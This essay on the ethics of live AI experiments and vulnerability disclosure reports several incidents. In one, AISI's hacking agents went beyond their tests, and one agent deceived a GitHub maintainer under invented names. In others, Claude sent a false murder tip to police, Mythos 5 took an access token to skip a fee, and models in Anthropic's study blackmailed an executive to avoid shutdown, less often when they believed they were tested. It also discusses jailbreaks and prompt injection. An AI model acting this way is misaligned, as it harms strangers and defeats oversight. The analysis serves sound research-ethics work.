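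The ethics committee at the researchers' university had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university issued a formal warning after the moderators complained. The researchers later decided not to publish, but only after the members had protested and Reddit had threatened legal action.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already studied persuasion using posts copied from the same forum. Its models wrote replies to the old posts, and testers rated the replies in private. That design harms nobody, but it measures something slightly different, since the testers were judging arguments aimed at someone else. As a compromise, the researchers could have recruited members who agreed that some of the replies they got over the next few months would come from AI. These members might have been a little more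 suspicious than usual, but they would still have been real people with real opinions, and nobody would have confided in an invented rape survivor without agreeing to that risk.

### Agents with an open connection

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives several AI agents their own computers and email accounts and a shared goal, while the public watches online. On Christmas Day 2025, when the goal was to perform random acts of kindness, a Claude agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Pike responded with a furious and obscene public post. The agents had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists that year. Most contained errors or made-up claims, and many never arrived because the agents had invented the addresses. After Pike's complaint, Sage told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

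One unwanted thank-you note is about the smallest harm an experiment can do to a stranger, and this one identified its sender as an AI, as the customs of internet scanning would require. Pike's anger seems to have been mainly about the AI industry and only triggered by the email. Still, the project gained almost nothing from emailing Pike, because Sage could have found a hundred volunteers to receive the emails and the agents would have behaved the same way.

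The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave agents full internet access for a much riskier task, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models in July, for which the institute had deliberately turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions, however, came from one long series by one agent.

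That agent more or less repeated the Minnesota experiment, though nobody had planned it. It found a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, seems to have mistaken it for part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code. Willison (2026), quoting AISI's technical paper, reports that the agent emailed the maintainers under invented names and set up a second account to vouch for the change. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and timed the second account's supportive comment to look independent. A maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

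Wu and Lu at least meant to step in before their patches did any damage. Nobody at AISI was following the agent closely enough to do that, which left an unpaid maintainer as the safety control for a government test. On 28 July, data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, set off a general security alert. AISI ended all the runs within an hour and published its account about a week later.

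AISI says it used permissive settings because measuring a model's maximum capability requires them, they were common in the field, and earlier models had made the risk look acceptable. It accepts that it didn't revisit that judgement soon enough. Some of the prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to treat going outside the task as the only way to succeed. Willison called the result "entirely unsurprising", given that the models had no filters and the network was unrestricted. That seems right for an attack of some kind, but AISI says it had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people. AISI's appeal to common practice is weaker because, by its own account, it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and so knew how to build them.

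A batch of less serious cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

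In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where people can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention ordinary forms.

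Security engineers would instead have listed the actions the model was allowed to take, because nobody can list in advance everything it shouldn't do on a random website. The test also didn't need the live site. Claude could have filled in the same form and pressed the same button on a saved copy of the page, without sending the tip to anyone.

A spam filter stopped the fake murder tip before any investigator saw it, but the police were still angry, partly because Anthropic took so long to tell them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports their statement that a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" was unacceptable. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic's own report). Most of the delay was therefore a failure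 to notice the tip. The remaining nine days are harder to excuse, because Anthropic says it waited for its technical review to finish, and the police could have started checking their records with only a date and the name of the website.

Not all the October cases came from tests. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Better test design wouldn't have prevented this. The incident looks more like behaviour customers may have to deal with.

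### The argument from realism

ML researchers reasonably argue for live testing because models behave differently when a setting looks like a test. A replica with empty inboxes and a fake company may be recognizable as a test, and a model that behaves well there may behave badly with real access. The laboratory would then release the model with false confidence, harming many more strangers than the live test would have affected.

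There is evidence that a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study, 16 models worked in simulated companies, and some of them blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This isn't a proper experiment, because the model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, but the gap is very large.

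The important factor in that result, though, was what the model believed. The executive and the company were fictional. Anthropic learned that belief makes a difference without involving any outsiders, so the finding supports building better replicas more than it supports experimenting on live systems.

Even with live access, an agent may not believe that its environment is real. AISI can't say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the scenario was fictional. Claude published a malicious package on the real internet after convincing itself that the internet was simulated. A live test can therefore hurt someone and still produce data as ambiguous as a simulation's.

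Laboratories also have easier ways to vary what a model believes. After its own incidents, Anthropic edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, then had the model continue from there. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. In September, two months after its accident on GitHub, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people install) more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic has also used experimental scenarios to catch agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling transcripts.

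A defender of live tests could answer that AISI might never have thought of simulating such attacks if an agent hadn't tried one for real. That is probably true of some surprises. The internet contains more odd opportunities than any designer will think of, and a replica includes only what somebody put there. But researchers could also look for surprises by letting an agent read the live web and holding every outgoing message until a person approves it. This would be slow, but it would still show what the agent tried to send.

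A different weakness of artificial tests is that they can push a model toward misconduct that ordinary use would never bring out. The online post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how strongly a prompt encourages a model to act on its own, so that researchers can compare a contrived prompt with the ones real businesses write. This comparison would help researchers interpret the results, and it doesn't require a live target.

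The argument for experimenting outside the laboratory is stronger when the question is about people. Researchers can't replicate a tired Linux maintainer or someone arguing about immigration late at night, and hired stand-ins behave differently. Strangers' consent also matters most in these experiments. Researchers can often ask for it beforehand in general terms, as drug trials do when patients agree that they may get a placebo. The argument is weak for experiments on models, because the model is already in the laboratory and the researchers aren't studying the outsiders.

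### Small harms to many and a large harm to one

Beneficence asks researchers to weigh harm against benefit, but simply adding up the harm can hide how serious it is. If an agent sends 300 pointless emails and each recipient wastes two minutes, the total loss is ten hours. A detective who spends ten hours on a false tip in a murder case loses the same amount of time, but few people would call the two harms equal. Each email recipient loses almost nothing, while the detective's lost time also harms a grieving family and perhaps a person whom the tip made look guilty.

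The two kinds of harm also call for different precautions. An opt-out is a decent substitute for consent when the harm to each person is tiny, because anyone who minds can leave after the first message. It doesn't help the detective, who finds out only after losing the time. Rare but serious harms have to be prevented in advance, for example by a rule against submitting forms to police forces, courts or hospitals.

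Small harms pose their own problem because nobody is hurt badly enough to complain. One laboratory's 300 emails are a nuisance. If 50 laboratories each sent that many every week, charities would have to pay somebody to sort through 15,000 emails a week. Internet scanning has already partly reached this point. Many companies now scan constantly, and a network owner who opts out of one study is still scanned by all the others.

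### What an ethics board might have decided

Existing boards are a poor guide here. The University of Minnesota's board decided that an experiment on Linux maintainers didn't involve human subjects, and the University of Zurich's board raised good objections that the researchers were free to ignore. Since the Linux experiment, security conferences have set up research ethics committees, but they review projects only after the researchers have done the work. It is therefore more useful to consider a hypothetical board of security researchers that meets before an experiment starts, follows the Menlo Report and can stop the experiment.

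| Experiment | Likely decision | Change that might have satisfied the board |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide scan that follows the customs | Allow | None needed |
| Hypocrite commits | Refuse | Approval from project leaders, who could block the patches |
| AI comments on Reddit | Refuse | Members who had agreed to receive some AI replies |
| AI Village | Allow, without email to strangers | Volunteer recipients |
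| AISI's hacking exercises | Refuse the open connection | A short list of permitted sites, and someone watching |
| Claude on random web pages | Allow reading, refuse submitting | Saved copies of the pages |

The board's refusal of the Reddit experiment is the most certain of these outcomes. The researchers deceived people about intimate subjects, profiled them and broke the forum's rules, and the ethics committee had foreseen the problem. Some members might have voted for the hypocrite commits, because the threat was real and the direct harm small. One interviewee in the study by Sri Ramulu and colleagues thought it could be unethical *not* to do a little harm for a lot of good. But other members of the board would have asked why the researchers couldn't tell anyone at Linux.

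AISI's test is the hardest to judge fairly. Early in 2026, a board might well have approved it, since earlier models had caused no trouble and the institute had a public purpose. But before AISI's agents went out of bounds between 25 and 28 July, OpenAI had announced that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a board meeting that week would have known about it.

Boards would also have to change what they examine. Wu and Lu could have shown a board their patches, and the Zurich team could have shown its invented personas. AISI hadn't planned for its agent to befriend and deceive a maintainer, so it couldn't have shown a board that plan. When an experiment uses an agent, the board can't review a list of intended actions. It has to ask which actions the agent's connection makes possible, and approve the experiment only if it could accept the worst of them.

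## Disclosing flaws: private notice, deadlines and publication

An experiment that harms nobody can still reveal a flaw that others could exploit. The researcher then has to decide whom to tell, how much to disclose and when. Most security researchers follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure: they tell the maker of the flawed product privately and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline. The main alternative is full disclosure, which means publishing immediately.

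CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the finder as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". In practice the process usually goes like this:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and writes down which versions have it and how to reproduce it.
2. The finder sends this privately to the maker. If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to try.
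3. The maker checks the report, and the two sides agree on a publication date.
4. The maker writes and tests a fix (a patch), and warns other companies that build the same code into their own products.
5. The maker releases the patch and somebody publishes a description, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.
6. If the date passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.

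Coordinators can't take every case. CERT/CC sometimes declines a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

In its early years CERT/CC generally kept a flaw quiet until the maker had a fix. System administrators complained that makers left serious flaws unfixed for months because nobody outside knew about them. From 1993 many of them used Bugtraq, a mailing list on which people published flaws in full, often with working attack code. They argued that criminals often knew about the flaws already, and that only embarrassment made makers act. Opponents replied that publishing attack code gave it to thousands of people who could never have written it themselves. In a 2001 essay against "information anarchy", Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, blamed published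 attack code for helping worms such as Code Red and Nimda.

By then, CERT/CC had chosen a compromise. CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from 9 October it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported at the time that it would still not publish exploits, which are programs that show how to use a flaw. The 45-day rule still applies, with exceptions for flaws that attackers are already using or that require unusually difficult changes. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC says that a shorter deadline wouldn't help because 45 days is already tough for a large organisation. It also says that finders who see no orderly process often feel they have to publish to force the maker to act.

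Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. Before the team set deadlines, Google's researchers had let makers choose the timing for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under the current rule, the team publishes details 30 days after a fix if the maker meets the deadline, and on day 90 if it doesn't. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

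By July 2025 the team had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them, or 4.5%, before users could get a patch. It had granted ten exceptions. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several makers.

These figures don't prove that the deadline caused the repairs, and many of the makers were large companies with paid security staff. Still, one maker's response time improved by 40% over seven years. In 2015, Google published a flaw before Microsoft could patch it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Since February of that year, Google has offered a 14-day extension to makers that are about to release a fix.

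### A survey of 80 papers

Lent and colleagues checked whether research on the security of language technology follows these customs. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of peer-reviewed papers on computational linguistics, for "security" together with terms for specific attacks, such as "backdoor" and "inversion". They left out "attack" and "defense" to avoid skewing the results. In January 2024 they collected 60 papers from 2019 to 2023, and that November they added 20 from 2024.

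They then coded each paper by hand. To check whether its authors had told a maker, they read the sections where such a statement would normally appear, then searched the text for words like "disclose", "contact" and "company". If they still found nothing, they coded the paper as "no".

None of the 80 papers declared a coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics. For 36% of the papers there was no usable code, because the link was missing, dead or led to an empty folder. Lent and colleagues count missing code as a failing too, since attackers will find time to rebuild an attack from its description while busy defenders may not. Some authors may have withheld their code out of caution, in which case the survey recommends explaining the decision in the paper.

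The count of zero is less damning than it looks because many of the papers attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was nobody to notify. Others attacked BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Meta released in 2018 and 2019. Lent and colleagues argue that the two companies should hear about flaws in these models because they are still in heavy use. That's true, but neither company can fix the copies that other people have already downloaded. It is more worrying that papers attacking newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's, also didn't mention telling the company, though some of the researchers may have done so without reporting it.

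Most papers at the leading 2024 security conferences didn't mention disclosing a flaw either, usually because the research hadn't turned up any in anyone's product. The language papers also came from one archive, and ML researchers who publish elsewhere sometimes disclose flaws. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, who worked out how to steal part of a commercial model, told OpenAI and published after the company responded.

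Their advice to researchers is to contact the maker 60 to 90 days before publication and to say so in the paper.

### Two jailbreak papers from 2026

Two more recent papers do explain their decisions, which were opposite. Both report jailbreaks of commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) describes trying to notify OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and holding back the findings to give them time. OpenAI replied within days, received a full transcript and passed it to the responsible teams. Anthropic gave no meaningful answer to emails in April and May, so Rivasseau wrote to individual researchers there, one of whom promised to circulate the report. Google didn't respond to two reports sent through the Gemini app.

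This is one person's account, and the reports went through very different channels. A reporting button in an app mostly collects complaints from ordinary users, so Google's security staff may never have seen Rivasseau's messages. But a company that wants to hear about jailbreaks should make it obvious where to report them, as software makers learned to do years ago.

Owiredu-Ashley notified nobody about the jailbreaks in *ADVERSA* (2026). The jailbreaks relied on ways of framing a request that other researchers had already documented, so Owiredu-Ashley saw no new technical vulnerability to report. The paper's exact prompts were withheld but offered to researchers who wanted to repeat the work.

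A security engineer would probably not accept that reason. Most software flaws also belong to types known for decades, but people still report each new one because the maker doesn't know that its product has it. Owiredu-Ashley could answer that a software maker can fix the reported flaw, while a company that blocks one misleading request will get a reworded version the next day. Even so, sending an email takes almost no effort, and the company might learn which of its models are weakest.

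### Whether a jailbreak can be handled like a bug

The two authors' disagreement partly reflects a difference between software flaws and attacks on models. Coordinated disclosure developed around software flaws, which usually have an identifiable maker who can patch them. It's also easiest when the flaw affects a single product and a deadline makes the maker work faster. These conditions hold less well for jailbreaks, or for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as an email or a web page.

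| Condition | Software bug | Prompt injection | Jailbreak that works on many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable maker | Usually | Often two: the model's maker and the app's | Many, plus anyone running a downloaded model |
| Possible patch | Usually | Partial, though limiting the agent's powers helps | Partial |
| One product | Often, unless products share code | Seldom | No |
| Deadline speeds repair | Good evidence | Plausible | Doubtful beyond the reported wording |

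If an email assistant obeys a malicious message and forwards its user's mail to a stranger, whoever finds the flaw should tell both the model's maker and the app's developer. The maker could train the model to ignore such messages, and the developer could make the assistant ask before it forwards anything. A jailbreak that also works on freely downloadable models is harder to deal with, because nobody can recall the copies. Lent and colleagues suggest a best-effort warning to the model's makers or on the page where people download it. Software sometimes has this problem too, for example when the maker of a medical implant has gone out of business.

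An older CSET report on disclosure warned that patches for ML systems often fix only part of a vulnerability while making the system slower, more expensive or less accurate. That warning still seems right, but CSET's description of attacks on ML systems as brittle and prone to fail is out of date. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman et al., 2026) describes a kind of prompt injection that worked in 43% to 83% of trials on nine commercial products. In a separate test, the researchers' filter, trained on examples of this attack, cut the success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% at a setting that would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless documents.

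Reducing the attack success rate to 3% is a large improvement, and an ML researcher could fairly call it a success. A security engineer would still consider the system vulnerable. If an attacker sends 100 malicious emails and each has an independent 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. The developer still has to limit what the agent can do after an attack succeeds.

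Flaws that affect several companies' products are the smallest difficulty, because security engineers have handled them before. For Spectre and Meltdown, several processor makers and software companies prepared fixes in secret for months. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed a similar process for AI, in which developers would tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. But secrets leak when many companies share them. Project Zero usually refuses to pass its reports to third parties for this reason, and because it has seen such arrangements slow down patches. ML researchers also like to test an attack on as many models as they can, and Lent and colleagues point out that corresponding personally with every maker doesn't scale the way testing does.

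The comparison between security engineering and machine learning is weakest on deadlines. Project Zero can count how many software makers met its deadline, but an AI company can change its model without telling anyone what it fixed. OpenAI, for instance, generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. An outsider can try the old jailbreak again, but if it fails, the company might only have blocked that wording.

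Publishing a jailbreak also does less for potential victims than publishing a software flaw. If a software maker misses a deadline and the flaw is published, the people who use the software can switch it off or watch for attacks. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and someone who might receive a fraudulent email written by the jailbroken model can't protect themselves by reading the prompt that produced it.

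ML researchers can reply that a claim nobody can check isn't science, and that other developers need real examples to test their own models. These are good reasons to share the prompts with people who can use them, but not necessarily to post them publicly. A reasonable rule would be for the finder to notify every model maker they can reach, then publish which models failed and how badly once the deadline arrives. Publishing the working prompts is a separate decision that depends on how much harm they could do. Prompt injection is closer to an ordinary software flaw, since publication lets customers restrict an agent's access while they wait for a fix.

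AI products also have plenty of ordinary bugs, such as the leak that Check Point found in ChatGPT's code sandbox, and these need no special treatment.

### AI companies as finders

AI companies now also find flaws in other people's software, which puts them in the same position as the researchers who report flaws to them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), adopted in June of that year, keeps reports private by default and requires a security engineer to review each one before it goes out. OpenAI doesn't commit to a publication date. It usually waits for the software maker's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maker doesn't respond or seems unlikely to act.

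OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this "an intentionally developer-friendly stance". OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that could take longer to repair properly. The stance is considerate toward a small team of volunteers. For a large company, it resembles the arrangement that Google tried for over a decade and abandoned because fixes came late or never. OpenAI's exceptions keep some pressure on makers, but a maker can't tell how long OpenAI will wait. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out that makers and finders both benefit from knowing the timetable in advance.

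OpenAI's report to JFrog about the Artifactory takeover was an unusual use of the disclosure process. Its policy covers flaws it finds while using other companies' products, but OpenAI probably didn't expect its own agents to find one by breaking in. The report was prompt, as it needed to be, because other companies also ran Artifactory and the agents had shown that the flaw was usable. Agents had also been using a trick to fetch web pages since May. If that trick relied on a flaw too, OpenAI could have told JFrog about it weeks earlier, but no one at OpenAI had recognised it as something to report.

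AI companies are less demanding of themselves when they receive reports. In one version of its bug bounty policy, Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. Yet it sets a deadline when it reports flaws to other makers. OpenAI is more consistent, since it sets no deadline for other makers and discusses timing with people who report flaws to it only once a fix is in place.

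### FFmpeg's quarrel with Google

The best-known dispute over AI-found bugs concerns FFmpeg, free video and audio software written mostly by volunteers and used by Chrome, VLC and many other programs. In 2025 Big Sleep, an AI bug-finder built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, reported a flaw in FFmpeg's code for decoding an old LucasArts video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a 1995 game.

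FFmpeg's volunteers fixed the bug quickly but were annoyed. On social media they called such reports "CVE slop" and said they took security extremely seriously, but unpaid people wrote the fixes. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* summarizes their demand as "Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs". TechSpot connects the dispute to Nick Wellnhofer's resignation as maintainer of libxml2, a library in every major web browser. Wellnhofer was tired of handling a stream of minor security reports without pay.

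Google had a better case than the age of the game suggests, because an attacker doesn't need anyone to play Rebel Assault II. If a program still includes the old decoder, a malicious video file may be able to make the program run it. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard defended Google, arguing that information about flaws is a public good even if it makes more work for maintainers.

Google had also been reporting bugs to FFmpeg for years without this kind of trouble. Google (2014) celebrated more than a thousand fixes from over two years of automated testing by its researchers. The researchers fed FFmpeg huge numbers of damaged files to see which ones crashed it, so automation alone doesn't explain the anger in 2025.

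Willis (2025) announced that Google's Project Zero was changing its timetable on a trial basis, and would reveal within about a week that it had reported a flaw. The notice names the maker, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Some coverage of the dispute wrongly implied that the flaw itself became public after a week. Willis wanted to help companies that build other people's code into their products, because they often take a long time to pass on a fix that already exists.

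CERT/CC's advice on partial information is "Don't tease." In its experience, a skilled person who hears that a flaw exists in some feature can often find it. Willis calls Google's notices an alert, "not a blueprint for attackers". Google is probably right that a notice gives attackers little help with a product like macOS, which everyone assumes has undiscovered flaws. The notice is less useful for FFmpeg, which has little control over when other companies update their copies, and it sets a public deadline for people who never agreed to one.

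Mark Atwood, an open-source specialist who used to work at Amazon, said he had to remind colleagues there that FFmpeg's developers "are not a vendor". This is the volunteers' strongest point. A deadline works on a company because customers might leave and managers can move staff onto the problem. FFmpeg has no sales to lose and can't order anyone to finish a fix on time. Google, which uses FFmpeg in its own products, could reasonably send a tested patch with each report. Project Zero says it often suggests patches, and sending one for a flaw in a thirty-year-old game format would have prevented much of the argument.

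### When finding outpaces repair

The numbers have since grown. By 2 November 2026, according to its public dashboard, Anthropic had used Claude to collect 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the reported flaws (12%).

That percentage will rise, because many of the reports are recent. But most of the reports (3,225) went to maintainers without the outside check, so some are probably false alarms that maintainers have to weed out themselves. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

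A fixed deadline can make volunteers hurry but doesn't add more of them, so when reports arrive faster than a project can fix them, some flaws become public without a patch. Suppose a project receives *N* reports at once, can repair *r* of them a month and has a deadline of *D* months. If *N* is larger than *r* × *D*, then *N* − *r* × *D* flaws become public unpatched. For example, if a project receives 60 reports and can fix five a month, a three-month deadline leaves 45 unpatched flaws in public, and a one-month deadline leaves 55.

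This also undermines Project Zero's defence of publishing unpatched flaws. The team argues that a *small number* of them makes little difference to attackers, who would need a lot of skilled work to turn a report into a reliable attack. Neither part of the argument can be relied on once AI finds thousands of flaws and can also write the attacks.

Some security people draw the opposite conclusion and want shorter deadlines. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (May 2026) reports that security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks the 90-day model rests on outdated assumptions, such as that the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw. In OODA Loop's *The 90 Day Disclosure Policy Is Dead*, Anand asks makers to patch every critical flaw immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* cites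 Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, two Linux flaws that became public before patches were widely available.

Anand's point about duplicate discovery is a reason to shorten deadlines. If attackers have similar tools, each week of secrecy protects users less than it used to. AI can also turn a patch into an attack quickly, but that is a reason to get users to install patches sooner, because the danger begins when the maker releases the patch, however long it took to write.

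Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's deadline from 90 days to a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for all others, starting with reports made on or after 1 January 2027. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, and the target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. Google Project Zero hasn't made the same change. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists a deadline of 28 January 2027 for flaws it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, 90 days earlier.

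A 30-day deadline would be hard on volunteers if Anthropic sent all its reports at once. It promises instead to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending large numbers of reports, and to include a possible patch where it can. At five reports a month, the project in the example above could repair all 60 flaws within the deadline, although the last would wait about a year. During that year, Anthropic would hold a list of unpatched flaws that criminals would want to steal, and the project's users wouldn't know about the flaws.

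Anthropic hasn't always kept to its own timetable. In mid-2026 the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic has since published details of many flaws on its dashboard. The leniency may have been kind to maintainers, but a deadline doesn't motivate them if the finder quietly ignores it.

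One good idea in the dashboard for handling a backlog is to publish a hash of each finding. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic can then prove what it knew when it published the hash, and it doesn't have to name the product at that stage, as Google does in its early notices.

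A fixed deadline still seems fair to a company that sells software and employs people to repair it. It seems fair to volunteers only if the finder limits the number of reports or helps with the repairs, by writing patches or paying someone to write them. AI companies can afford to do both. Users would also benefit from knowing which projects have fallen far behind. A monthly count of unpatched serious flaws in each large project would help attackers very little and might persuade the companies that depend on a library like libxml2 to pay for its upkeep before the last maintainer leaves.

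## Withholding models, methods and evidence

Security researchers can delay a flaw report knowing that a patch should eventually make publication mostly harmless. AI companies cite safety when they withhold a trained model, a method for building or misusing one, or the evidence for a claim. There may never be a patch that makes these safe to release, so the delay has no natural end. Secrecy can also benefit the company, because it keeps competitors from copying the model and critics from checking the evidence.

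### GPT-2 and responsible disclosure

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs. Laboratories normally published such models in full, but OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam.

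OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure. It admitted other researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped few would at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the risks. In May it adopted staged release, publishing a larger version and giving selected partners the largest ones to study.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) describes a largely negative reaction from academic language researchers, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios (*Keeping AI away from the bad guys*) that the decision to withhold the full model felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long term.

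The digital rights group EFF objected to the borrowed term because a software maker can fix a flaw in its product, but nobody could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake text. OpenAI had also set no date for releasing the model. EFF thought waiting would only increase the risk, as powerful institutions built their own versions while the public learned little about them. It also complained that a few journalists could try the full model while academics could not.

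Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that secrecy suits destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones lose much of their power once people know about them. Photoshop, Zhang argued, did little damage because everybody learned that photographs could be fake. Zhang suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

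The delay didn't stop others from copying the model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a replica before OpenAI released the full model, partly to show that withholding it was futile. OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. But the request for restraint had some effect. CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* describes how Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a replica in defiance of OpenAI but kept it private after talking to the company and others.

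OpenAI released the full model in November. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse, although OpenAI's partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detection program caught about 95% of the model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on. At that rate, about 500 of every 10,000 fake reviews written by the model would go undetected.

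The critics were probably right about this model, since replicas were already circulating and no wave of abuse followed, though nobody knows what would have happened after an immediate release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that included OpenAI, still told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment" because it made the field discuss when to publish risky work.

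### Whether publication favours attackers or defenders

OpenAI's critics had also borrowed arguments from security. A University of Washington team published Grover, a model designed to write fake news. They argued that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study one, and that obscurity would not protect anyone. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) traced these arguments to security's debates about software flaws and asked whether they still work for AI.

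Their answer depends on who gains more from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery themselves, or if they lack the skill to use it. The biggest gains go to people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For defenders it also matters whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Their examples vary widely on this:

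| Published knowledge | Available defence | How the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Mostly by automatic update |
| A weakness in master-key locks | A different lock system | One building at a time |
| How to imitate a voice | Distrust of familiar voices | Everyone changes a habit |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none | It doesn't |

In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in locks. Publishing weaknesses was normal in his field, but locksmiths, who knew how long it would take to replace the locks, accused him of being irresponsible.

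Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble voice imitation, which criminals had already used to pose as a chief executive on the telephone. Software that recognises fake voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls and deal with the false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is only part of a case for secrecy.

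They also rejected the excuse that someone else will publish soon, and said a researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make. That is a good test for a field that can agree on a rule, but it is less helpful to a single laboratory whose competitors won't follow the rule.

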